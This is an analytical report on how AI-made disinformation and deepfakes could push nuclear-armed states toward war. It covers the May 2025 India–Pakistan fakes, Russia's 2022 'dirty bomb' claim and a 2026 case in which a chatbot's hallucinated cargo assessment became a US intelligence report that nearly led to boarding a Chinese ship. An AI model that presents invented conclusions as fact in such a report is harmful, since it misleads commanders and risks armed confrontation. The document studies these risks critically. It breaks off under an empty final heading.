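# Jamie Kwong and the risk of AI-enabled disinformation in nuclear crises

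## The argument about disinformation, and what Kwong has said

Jamie Kwong is a fellow in the Nuclear Policy Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Her subjects include nuclear deterrence, the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and public opinion about those weapons. She does not appear to have published or spoken on the risk of AI-enabled disinformation in nuclear crises. Other analysts fear that people could use artificial intelligence to make or spread falsehoods that push two nuclear-armed states from a confrontation into a war. Kwong's research bears only on the part of their argument about public pressure on leaders.

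Disinformation is false information spread to deceive people, while misinformation is spread without that intent. One story can be both, as when a government plants it and people pass it on in good faith. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency also distinguishes the two by intent, in definitions included in *Nuclear Mis- and Disinformation and Impacts to the American Public*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it passes for real. AI can also produce falsehoods that nobody intended, called hallucinations, which a model presents as fact.

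The remaining terms come from nuclear strategy. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. Signalling is a state's use of words and military moves to show an adversary what it intends. A crisis is stable when neither side has a strong incentive to strike first or escalate.

### Three routes to escalation

Much of the argument took shape in *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a 2020 volume from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. It deals mainly with social media and treats deepfakes mostly as a tool of the near future. In the opening chapter, *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) argue that people can now manipulate the stability of a crisis faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale than ever before. Two other contributors, Kristin Ven Bruusgaard and Jaclyn Kerr, point out that nuclear weapons deter only if a crisis carries some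 risk of nuclear use. The worry is that false information could increase that risk by misleading leaders, stirring up the public, or distorting the signals between adversaries.

Leaders can misjudge an adversary even without online disinformation. Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, argued in the 1980s that deterrence often fails because leaders misread each other's intentions and capabilities. Jablanski and colleagues think the large volume of data now available, which ought to reduce such errors, gives manipulators more opportunities. Time pressure makes the problem worse. Land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, so a leader who believes that enemy warheads are on the way may feel pressure to launch before they arrive. Under that pressure, people tend to rely on quick intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, when the decision calls for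 slow deliberation. A leader who reads raw social media feeds as well as vetted intelligence has more chances to seize on false information.

In December 2016 a fake-news site, AWD News, ran an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear retaliation. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". According to Kumleben and Woolley in *Gaming Communication on the Global Stage*, the Israeli Defense Ministry denied the threat, also on Twitter, and the worst result was embarrassment for Asif. So a crude falsehood can reach a senior official of a nuclear-armed state and prompt him to issue a public reminder of its nuclear weapons. But a denial was enough to end the exchange, and a minister's tweet is much less serious than an order to the armed forces.

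Evidence about warning systems themselves is thinner. *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020), a workshop report from the Institute for Security and Technology, looked for lessons in anti-vaccination campaigns and in gang, ethnic and terrorist violence, where false alarms on social media had fed real conflict. The analogies are limited because a nuclear power, unlike a street gang, can check a rumour against satellites and radar, though officials still have to believe the instruments over the rumour.

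Disinformation works more slowly when it acts through the public. A false report of an atrocity or an attack angers people, they demand a response, and a leader who would have waited finds it harder to wait. Jablanski and colleagues cite research by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, based on evidence from China, which found that publics strongly disapprove of inaction after a provocation. Kelly Greenhill, another contributor to the Hoover volume, adds that rumours and conspiracy theories can create resolve where there was none, and that leaders who have threatened an enemy in public find it hard to back down.

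Jablanski and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is inferred. They call the inference from laboratory psychology to mass opinion "suggestive, but not dispositive", and allow that social media may only reveal opinions people already held. In the same volume, Ben O'Loughlin doubts that disinformation easily penetrates long-standing social networks, though he thinks it could mobilise people powerfully.

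Leaders' messages can be misread even when none of them is false. Williams (2020), in *Last week's Twitter hack could have been much, much worse*, counted the tweets sent during the ten-day crisis between the United States and Iran in January 2020. President Trump tweeted more than 181 times, 69 of them about Iran. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, tweeted about the crisis 12 times. On 3 January the US secretary of state sent 23 tweets about meetings with allies and a peaceful resolution, and the next day Trump threatened to hit Iran "very hard". Iranian officials had to work out which of these messages reflected American policy, and a forged one would have been hard to spot among so many real ones.

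A state's disinformation can also mislead its own officials about the other side. Jeffrey Lewis's chapter in the Hoover volume describes how Russian official sources spread false stories that the United States could convert its missile defence sites in Poland and Romania to hold nuclear-armed offensive missiles. According to Lewis, Russian arms control negotiators came to believe the stories and cited them as American treaty violations.

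### The Cuban missile crisis with social media

Jablanski and colleagues retell the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 to show the routes working together. President Kennedy had days to deliberate privately with advisers before announcing that the United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. In the retelling, an open-source investigation group such as Bellingcat finds the missile sites in commercial satellite images and publishes the images on 12 October, four days before Kennedy actually learned of the sites. The pictures alarm millions of people. Adversaries run information operations to cast doubt on the facts and divide the NATO allies, while trolls spread rumours and selective leaks.

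Then Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and the news is out within the hour. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, want to invade, but Kennedy overrules them and chooses a blockade. Disgruntled Pentagon officials leak the invasion plan through anonymous accounts to force him to change course. Under that pressure, Kennedy may no longer be free to choose which of two letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to answer. That choice helped calm the real crisis.

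The stakes of the leaked plan were higher than anyone in Washington knew. William Perry, who later became US defence secretary, has noted that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons and authority to use them against an invasion. Public demands for an invasion would have favoured the option most likely to lead to nuclear use.

The story is a persuasive account of lost time but a weaker argument about disinformation, because several of its most damaging events involve true information. The satellite pictures are genuine, the plane is down, and the leaked plan is real. Kennedy loses secrecy, and with it the days in which to think slowly. Disinformation makes that loss worse, since someone has to spend scarce hours finding out what is true, but he would have had to hurry even without any fakes. The retelling also includes only the harms of social media. Leaders have used it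 to call for peace and to open negotiations, as Freedman and Williams observe in their book on information campaigns in recent crises.

That book is the most direct reply to the general argument. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, and Heather Williams, who counted the Iran tweets, examined the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019, the US–Iran confrontation of 2020, China's messaging during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Russia–Ukraine conflict from 2013 to 2023. They conclude that "a tweet alone cannot escalate a crisis". Foreign campaigns seldom changed minds, because people distrust unfamiliar sources and stories that contradict what they believe. The military and political stakes mattered far more. But they allow that a campaign aimed at a government's own citizens can rally patriotic feeling, which then puts pressure on the government to escalate.

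Their evidence is strongest against the idea that a foreign power can talk another country's public into war. It is weaker against the fear of a forgery that needs to fool only a few officials for an hour. The failure of mass persuasion is irrelevant to that fear, and so are the many crises in which nothing of the kind happened, because the feared event is rare.

### What AI adds

In 2018, automated disinformation mostly meant bots, which are accounts run by software to look like people. Jablanski and colleagues cite an estimate that bots made up about 15 percent of Twitter's 335 million users. Bots could promote a story or drown out a rival one, but a person usually still had to write the story. Generative AI can produce the text, pictures and voices, which makes disinformation cheaper and increases its volume. It also lets one operator tailor the same falsehood to many audiences, with one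 version for frightened parents near a border and another, in the dry style of a field report, for analysts.

Machine learning has also made deepfakes easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings, as Wilde (2025) notes in *Pyrite or Panic?*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. Asif fell for a plain written story, so a falsehood does not need to be realistic to succeed, but realism makes it slower to check. An analyst who can spot a fake by looking at it can dismiss it in minutes. If looking is not enough, the analyst has to trace the source or wait for other evidence, and a crisis may not allow time for that. Kumleben and Woolley warn of the opposite risk, that a long run of false alarms from repeated fakes could teach people to ignore real ones.

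Herbert Lin, one of the three who wrote the Hoover chapter, has since recast the argument around AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes Lin's three hypothetical scenarios, in which AI shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and destabilises nuclear signalling. The contamination of intelligence is the main addition. The older argument focused on a leader distracted by social media, whereas in this one the falsehood is in the briefing that should have corrected it.

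The Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. Because this claim is about how governments behave, hypothetical scenarios cannot establish it. It needs evidence from real cases, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is among the most useful.

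### Kwong's work and its bearing on public pressure

Kwong has a doctorate in War Studies from King's College London. Her dissertation, on US public opinion of North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, won the college's prize for an outstanding thesis. According to the Carnegie Endowment's staff profile, *Jamie Kwong*, her research now covers transatlantic deterrence and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It also covers the P5 process, in which the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) consult one another. She wrote the Carnegie paper *How Climate Change Challenges the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*. Lately she has worked on nuclear power at sea. Her most recent work on the subject, *A Nuclear Odyssey at Sea* (Kwong and Dalton, 2026), written with a Carnegie colleague, examines its commercial uses. Her one recorded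 suggestion on AI, made at a Chatham House discussion in London in November 2024, concerned a P5 statement on keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

Kwong's closest link to the disinformation debate dates from her time as a student. According to a European Leadership Network biography, she was then a research assistant to Heather Williams on projects whose topics included the impact of social media on conflict escalation. King's College London's *Twitter Escalation* probably describes the same work, though it does not name her. The project ran from September 2018 to April 2020, with funding from the US Department of Defense and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and combined data analysis with crisis simulations. Three groups of master's students played the first simulation.

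Williams and Drew (2020) set out their conclusions from the project in *Escalation by Tweet*, judging the United States "asymmetrically vulnerable" to disinformation on Twitter. Williams supported this by noting that about 20 percent of Americans used the platform, against 6 percent of Russians and 1 percent of Indians. Those figures measure how many people might see a falsehood, not how many would believe it or act on it. Initial findings from research on the same question, presented in CSIS's *Mean Tweets*, were less alarming. They suggested that most tweets in a crisis are "cheap talk", words with few consequences for the sender, and that audiences interpret them according to what they already think.

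Kwong's own research has been on how people form opinions about nuclear weapons. In a talk at a peace studies conference, which the University of Oxford's *Jamie Kwong* page dates to July 2021, she warned against taking polls at face value. Few polls test what respondents know. Wording also matters a good deal. For example, people rate North Korea a greater threat when the question contains the word "nuclear". Most people rarely think about nuclear weapons, and on distant foreign policy questions they tend to take cues from elites, meaning officials, experts and commentators they respect.

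That picture partly fits the fear that the public can be manipulated. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that public support for nuclear use in survey experiments is "alarmingly high and malleable", and links the gap between public and elite views to the public's low knowledge and interest. But accurate information may also change people's opinions. In the same University of Oxford talk, Kwong described research in which support for nuclear use fell once respondents had vivid information about the physical effects of an attack. South Koreans' support for a national nuclear arsenal also fell when the questions mentioned the economic and security drawbacks.

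In *Messaging and the Bomb*, published in *The Nonproliferation Review*, Kwong (2024) used an original survey of the US public to find out which types of elite messaging, if any, affect attitudes toward nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. This matters for the disinformation argument because, if messages from elites move the public, a falsehood becomes much more dangerous once a minister or a well-known commentator repeats it. If they do not, public pressure is harder to exploit than the Hoover authors feared.

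*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, a comparable experiment with 1,219 Americans, found that negative messages from the US government and cues about what a respondent's social group thinks could each shift opinion on the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. But Kwong told her Oxford audience that in Japan, support for the treaty stayed fairly high even after people had heard their government's arguments against it.

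None of this work puts respondents in a crisis. People can report their attitudes toward proliferation at leisure, and the survey behind *Messaging and the Bomb* tested what elites say about policy. A deepfake of a burning airbase purports to show an event, and it reaches people who may be frightened and have only minutes to decide whether to share it. Even if they believe it, their anger changes what a state does only if it reaches a leader who gives way to it.

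## Fake recordings and images in the India–Pakistan crisis of May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days while fake recordings and images of the fighting spread in both countries. Some writers have since called it a near miss in which AI fakes could have started a nuclear war. The crisis is a good test of that argument because fact-checkers traced many of the fakes within days and researchers have dated the main military moves almost to the hour.

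### The four days

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, India struck nine sites it called terrorist camps. Pakistan said it shot down six Indian jets in response. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary, finds evidence for up to four.

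Over the next two nights Pakistan appears to have sent waves of drones into India, and India attacked Pakistani air defence radars. Early on 10 May India hit about eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad, which is just over a mile from the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners. Pakistan fired drones and short-range ballistic missiles at Indian bases.

At 7:30 that morning Reuters reported, citing the Pakistani military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. By 10:30 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, who had answered the fake Israeli threat in 2016, had denied it. American officials were meanwhile pressing both governments to stop fighting. According to the timeline in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), Pakistan's head of military operations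 called his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m. Indian time and got no answer. The two men spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed a ceasefire at 3:30 p.m., by which time fewer than 200 people had died.

### The nuclear alert recording

The most alarming fake in later accounts is an audio clip in which a senior Pakistani commander declares a nuclear alert. *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, published in Modern Diplomacy on 6 July 2025, says that people shared the clip widely in the hours after the Nur Khan strike, along with AI-made satellite images and deepfake videos of explosions. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, said nearly the same thing that September. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, repeated the claim with a link to the Modern Diplomacy article and added that the clips spread faster than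 any intelligence service could verify them.

None of these accounts names the commander or says who made the recording, where it first appeared or how many people heard it. No fact-check or news report from May 2025 seems to mention it, although fact-checkers in both countries were debunking much less serious fakes. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, debunked an AI-made picture of a wrecked cricket stadium. Clary discusses the nuclear rumours of the crisis in some detail but does not mention the clip. It may have existed, since a recording shared on WhatsApp can escape notice. But the three accounts may all derive from a single undocumented sentence, so the clip should not count as an established event.

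### The forged admission

The best-documented deepfake began to spread on 8 May. It shows Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) suggests that the forger used footage from a news conference Chaudhry had given that day. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News traced the footage to 27 December 2024. Its evidence is better, because the same journalists sit in the same order and wear the same clothes in the deepfake and the December video. A detection tool scored the audio as 99 percent AI-generated and the visuals as 3 percent, which is consistent with a forged voice over genuine video.

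The clip's maker is unknown, though The Express Tribune blamed Indian accounts for circulating it. It spread on X, Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, and then Indian news outlets picked it up. News18 Bangla broadcast part of it. The Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal reported the admission as fact, and later deleted or rewrote their stories.

An account on X said the video looked altered on the day it appeared. Chatterjee published a full debunking, *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, at 1:15 p.m. on 9 May. It reported an analysis by Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that the voice was AI-generated and the lips did not match it. Although this was fast for journalism, many viewers had probably already seen the clip and moved on, since viral posts can get half their engagement in under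 two hours, according to research that Beaty cites.

In the rest of the forged speech, Chaudhry appears to ask for dialogue and say that Pakistan does not believe in war. An Indian official who believed the whole speech might have become overconfident, but would have had no reason to fear an attack.

### Satellite images and strike footage

Forged satellite images are more serious, because genuine ones are often the best check on governments' claims. In 2019, India bombed an alleged militant camp at Balakot and claimed 300 dead, but Reuters used satellite images to show that the buildings were still standing, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*. In 2025, the Indian Air Force published satellite images of nine of the sites it had struck.

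Pro-Pakistan accounts circulated images of their own. One picture of India's Adampur airbase seemed to show craters where a battery of S-400s, India's most advanced air defence missiles, had stood. It drew more than a million views on X. NDTV reported that a forger had added black spots to imitate craters, and that current images of the base showed no damage. A second picture, supposedly of a wrecked radar at Bhuj, showed what were probably oil stains in a vehicle yard. The analyst Damien Symon pointed out on 6 June that the picture dated from February, before the fighting.

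Pakistani officials had themselves claimed that the S-400 was destroyed, so the Adampur picture supported an official story. On 13 May, three days after the ceasefire, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited the base and was photographed in front of an intact S-400. IANS's *India exposes Pakistan's S-400 lies with one picture from Adampur* called this a rebuttal. It is the clearest case of a leader responding to one of these falsehoods.

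The timing also counts against the more dramatic accounts. A doctored image of India's Jammu airbase appeared on 11 May and the image of the cricket stadium appeared on 12 May, both after the fighting had stopped.

Most of the false strike footage did not involve AI. On 7 May, the first day of the strikes, DW's *Fake news spreading after India strikes Pakistan* (2025) identified old videos of attacks on Israel among the false footage. BOOM (2025) found that the Indian outlets Aaj Tak, Business Today and ABP News had aired October 2023 footage of Israeli strikes on Gaza as India's attack on Pakistan. A clip said to show damage at Nur Khan actually showed Khartoum airport, and the word "Sudan" was legible on an aircraft's tail.

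The falsehoods most directly related to nuclear weapons also came late. According to one rumour, India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. The Indian Air Force denied the strike on 12 May. A forged Pakistani safety bulletin dated 13 May then purported to confirm a leak, listing its time as "24-55 hours". Geo News' *Fake document claims radiation leak in Pakistan after India conflict* exposed the forgery the next day.

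### Did the fakes move anyone?

Strategists have long pictured escalation as a ladder. Herman Kahn's version, from the 1960s, had 44 rungs. Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, argues that a modern crisis could instead jump from propaganda and other contests short of combat to the brink of nuclear war, as if through a wormhole. Disinformation might cause such a jump through a "fake-out", in which a leader believes a forgery and acts before anyone exposes it. It might also do so if a leader acts on a story they know is false because the public believes it.

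There is no record of a fake recording or image tricking either country into an attack in May 2025. The fighting looked much more like step-by-step escalation. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries, found that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Both sides were responding to real attacks. India's air force said the strikes of 10 May were a reply to Pakistani drones. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that the strike on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate".

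Public pressure is harder to rule out, because broadcasters repeated falsehoods and some people spread them on purpose. The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian outlet, told its roughly 459,000 followers on X, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." Global Voices (2025) quoted the post and also listed false claims from Pakistani accounts, such as reports of attacks on civilians at an Indian airbase. Indian television channels falsely reported that Indian troops had entered Pakistan. Julia Morse and Tyler Pratt, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare*, add that AI models often hallucinated events when people used them to check such claims.

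Many of these stories portrayed the audience's own side as winning. That could feed demand for more strikes, but it could also make it easier for a government to stop, since a public that believes it has won does not need more fighting. Both governments declared victory after the ceasefire, and McClafferty lists face-saving narratives among the factors that helped end the crisis. Nobody has measured which effect was stronger.

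Official statements did more than deepfakes to confuse signals between India and Pakistan. Pakistan denied sending drones on the night of 7 May, so Pakistanis saw India's retaliation the next morning as a new attack. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should already have retaliated. At about 1:45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman said India had fired six missiles that landed in India. Clary finds no evidence for this. He suggests that Pakistan either wanted a pretext for launching its own missiles or had misread signs of the coming Indian strike.

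Forgers also made deepfakes of US President Donald Trump, on whom both sides relied to pass messages. Soch Fact Check reported one, online by 5 May, in which Trump threatens to destroy Pakistan if it attacks India. In another, he accuses India of breaking the ceasefire and warns of nuclear conflict. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* traced that video to a 2020 news conference. Both governments were in contact with Washington by phone, so neither had to accept such a clip without checking it.

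According to Modern Diplomacy, neither India nor Pakistan had set up a way to cross-check suspected fakes with the other. They had a military hotline, but on the most dangerous morning it took four hours for the two operations chiefs to speak. Journalists were better able to check across the border. When BOOM wanted to verify the radiation bulletin, its Pakistani counterpart Geo Fact Check asked the ministry in Islamabad on its behalf, and BOOM published the denial.

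### What one ceasefire can prove

There is little evidence for Nazir and Imtiaz's claim that disinformation during the crisis could easily have led to a longer conflict, possibly a nuclear one. American alarm, for instance, cannot have started with the nuclear alert recording, because Vice President JD Vance phoned Modi about the danger of "dramatic escalation" on the evening of 9 May, hours before the strike that the recording supposedly followed. McClafferty ranks the real strike on Nur Khan as a greater danger than disinformation, though she calls disinformation a potential accelerant of unintended escalation. Several interviewees said that the many contradictory reports made it hard to tell which sources to trust.

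The ceasefire is only weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a crisis like this one carries a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war. The probability of a peaceful ending is 90 percent in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second. After one peaceful ending, the observer should lower the probability of the more dangerous case only from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

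How the crisis unfolded is better evidence than how it ended, and it is fairly reassuring about these particular fakes, which were mostly crude, flattering to their audience or late. It is less reassuring about a convincing fake released at a tense moment. For three hours on 10 May, a fake recording of a nuclear alert would have been consistent with a genuine Reuters report that Pakistan's nuclear authority was about to meet. The next crisis, which one of McClafferty's interviewees said "will not start from zero", may also begin at a higher level of violence.

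### Research on publics and leaders

After its project on Twitter and escalation, King's College London asked 61 specialists to score ten technologies on how they might affect a crisis over the next decade and how hard they would be to develop. Favaro and Williams (2021) reported the results to the UK Parliament. Technologies that distort information came out as both the most consequential and the most likely to be developed. This group included satellite jamming and spoofing as well as deepfakes, so the result does not isolate the effect of a fake video. The scores also reflect what specialists expected in 2021, before generative AI was in wide use.

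Evidence on how the public reacts is thin and mixed. Morse and Pratt say that in their research, messages from foreign governments significantly reduced Americans' willingness to punish other countries for breaking international law. Their article gives no sample size or effect size. If the finding holds, strategic messaging can calm a public as well as inflame it. A direct test would put people in a simulated nuclear crisis, show some of them a deepfake and compare how many in each group demanded retaliation. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to be available. Even that test would be weak evidence of how leaders would react, because they have intelligence services to consult and more to lose.

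### The 2026 war with Iran

More ambitious fakes appeared when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Deepfakes and old videos appeared to show explosions at American bases, fires in Tel Aviv and the sinking of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, none of which had happened. The Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" satellite images that supposedly showed the destruction of American radar equipment in Qatar. Channels TV reported that the "after" image was an AI-generated fake.

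The Adampur forgery the year before only required adding some black spots to a photograph, and its known distributors were social media accounts. In the Iranian case, a state-aligned newspaper published the fake under its own name. The Iran war is less comparable to a nuclear crisis, though, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to a false alarm.

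## False claims that reached governments: Russia's "dirty bomb" story and a US report on a Chinese ship

The fakes of May 2025 circulated mostly among the public and in newsrooms, but in two other cases a false claim went directly to people who command armed forces. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister told his counterparts in NATO countries that Ukraine was planning to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. In the spring of 2026 an American intelligence report said that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Western governments rejected the Russian story at once, but the US military believed the report about the ship and sent up aircraft.

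### The "dirty bomb" claim of October 2022

Russia's "dirty bomb" story was months old by the time ministers heard it. On 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion, the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda noted that Ukraine had asked NATO for protective clothing and gloves, and concluded that Ukraine must be preparing a "large-scale man-made disaster". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions* lists the article, along with photos containing grammatical errors that native Ukrainian speakers would be unlikely to make. In May, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), Telegram channels that support the Kremlin twisted remarks from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into a story that Ukraine was making a dirty bomb.

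In the autumn Russia's leaders made the claim, after two months of Russian setbacks on the battlefield, according to CSIS's *Six Days in October*. The state news agency RIA Novosti ran an article on the supposed plot, apparently on the morning of 23 October. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, then raised it in calls with the French, Turkish and British defence ministers, according to Ukrinform's *Russian media, officials spreading disinformation about Ukraine's plans to use 'dirty bomb'*. The next day Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov said that two Ukrainian organisations had instructions to build the bomb and that the work was in its "final stage". He added that Kyiv meant to accuse Russia of using a weapon of mass destruction, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022). President Vladimir Putin repeated the allegation to intelligence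 chiefs from former Soviet republics that week, and Russia's ambassador to the United Nations demanded a Security Council meeting.

Moscow offered no evidence. On 24 October a senior US military official told reporters the allegations were false and that the United States monitored the matter "very closely on a daily basis", according to The Washington Times (2022). Defence analysts pointed out that Ukraine was already gaining ground with conventional forces and that fallout from a dirty bomb would endanger its own people. *The 'Dirty Bomb' and 'Ukraine's Nuclear Weapons'*, an anonymous debunking page, reports that Ukraine invited IAEA inspectors, who found nothing.

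No Western government seems to have believed the story, but several were alarmed that Russia was telling it. Hennigan (2022) reported in Time that the Russian defence ministry said it was preparing its forces to operate amid radioactive contamination, and that Western leaders suspected Moscow of creating a pretext for its own escalation. Russia might set off a dirty bomb itself, blame Ukraine, and use the incident to justify a nuclear strike. A false claim can therefore raise the fear of nuclear war even among officials who know it is false, because they wonder why the other side is making it.

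Polina Sinovets argues that Russia made the "dirty bomb" allegations to intimidate, according to a summary of her essay in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026). In her account, Putin used the allegations to justify in advance a possible Russian use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Russia was trying to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops from southern Kherson across the Dnipro River, and Putin wanted to deter Ukraine and its allies from destroying the troops on the way. Sinovets concludes that the world was very close to a second Cuban missile crisis (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists newsletter, 2026).

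Her explanation fits the timing and accounts for why Shoigu telephoned ministers he could hardly expect to convince. It is harder to establish whether the threat worked, because an army can escape across a river for many other reasons. That would take evidence that Ukraine or its allies held back because of the threat. The claim also got the Russian and American militaries talking. Russia's chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, spoke to his American counterpart, Mark Milley, on 24 October for the first time since May, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

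Sinovets says that Putin's campaign included deepfakes. These may have helped spread the story among the public, but it reached governments through Shoigu's own calls to ministers, a general's statement and a letter to the Security Council, none of which required AI. Disbelief abroad has not stopped Moscow from making such claims. Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Russian intelligence service accused France and Britain of considering a transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine, and that all three governments quickly denied it.

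### The report on a Chinese ship

The other case, which CNN disclosed on 18 September 2026, centred on AI. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the report on the Chinese ship circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and immediately caused alarm.

The US report began when a special operations analyst who had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (from intercepted transmissions) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst missed the error and used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report in the standard format. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*,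 notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

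The story was a hallucination that became misinformation when the analyst passed it on in good faith. It was not disinformation, because nobody appears to have planted it to deceive anyone, so the case is not evidence that an adversary can use AI to fool the US military. It does show that a false statement can get into a finished intelligence report, and commanders reading that report could not have told whether a chatbot or a foreign spy had introduced the error.

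The error was more believable because the report had several features that normally make one trustworthy. The chatbot had drawn on classified material, which readers tend to take more seriously than a story on social media. The standard format made it look as though someone had followed the usual procedures. People made every decision along the way, but their involvement did not by itself ensure that anyone checked the claim. The analyst may have shown automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without examining it. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching them. Organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and under its January 2026 strategy the Pentagon aims to make the US military an "AI-first" force.

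One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) takes a similar view in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* and complains that the technology industry prefers to worry about imaginary doomsdays. Both probably overstate the danger. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious diplomatic incident, and a nervous crew or boarding party might have fired shots. But leaders in Beijing and Washington would still have had many chances to stop before a war, let alone a nuclear one. The evidence is also limited, because it comes from four anonymous people who spoke to one news organisation. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

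### Lin's scenarios and the two cases

Herbert Lin set out his three scenarios of AI-driven escalation in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in March 2026, before the ship case became public. He includes more than outright lies, because provocative posts, true but misleading information and distractions can also corrupt what leaders know. Language models take so little expertise to use that many more people can now produce such material.

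In the scenario about perceptions, AI-made content influences how people understand a crisis. It is well established that AI can make such content and that it reaches leaders. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary sceptical of many fears about AI and nuclear weapons, says that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and promoted them online. Whether a leader would give a military order because of such an image remains conjecture. Neither case is an example of this, because the ministers Shoigu called did not believe him and the officers who prepared the boarding were acting on an intelligence report.

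Events have supported the scenario about contaminated intelligence more than the others. Lin expects AI to overload analysts and shorten the time they have to decide, so that false material gets into the assessments leaders depend on. In the ship case, a false statement entered an assessment, passed from the analyst to commanders and led forces to move. The error was accidental, so nobody has shown that an adversary could plant one and predict what the chatbot would do with it. The order at stake was to board a ship, so the effect of false intelligence on a decision to launch nuclear weapons also remains untested.

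Lin's remaining scenario concerns nuclear signalling. The dirty bomb claim shows that a falsehood can itself work as a nuclear signal. Western officials had to decide, without trusting anything Russia said, whether Russia was bluffing, preparing an excuse or actually afraid. But a human minister sent that signal under his own name. For AI to destabilise signalling in the way Lin fears, it would have to create a false signal that the other side takes for a real one, or so much noise that the other side misses a real one. No such case is on record between nuclear powers.

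All of these scenarios also require an adversary to respond, and then a further response that involves nuclear weapons. Neither case went that far. The Americans never reached the Chinese ship, so China had no boarding to respond to, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

### A third party that starts a war

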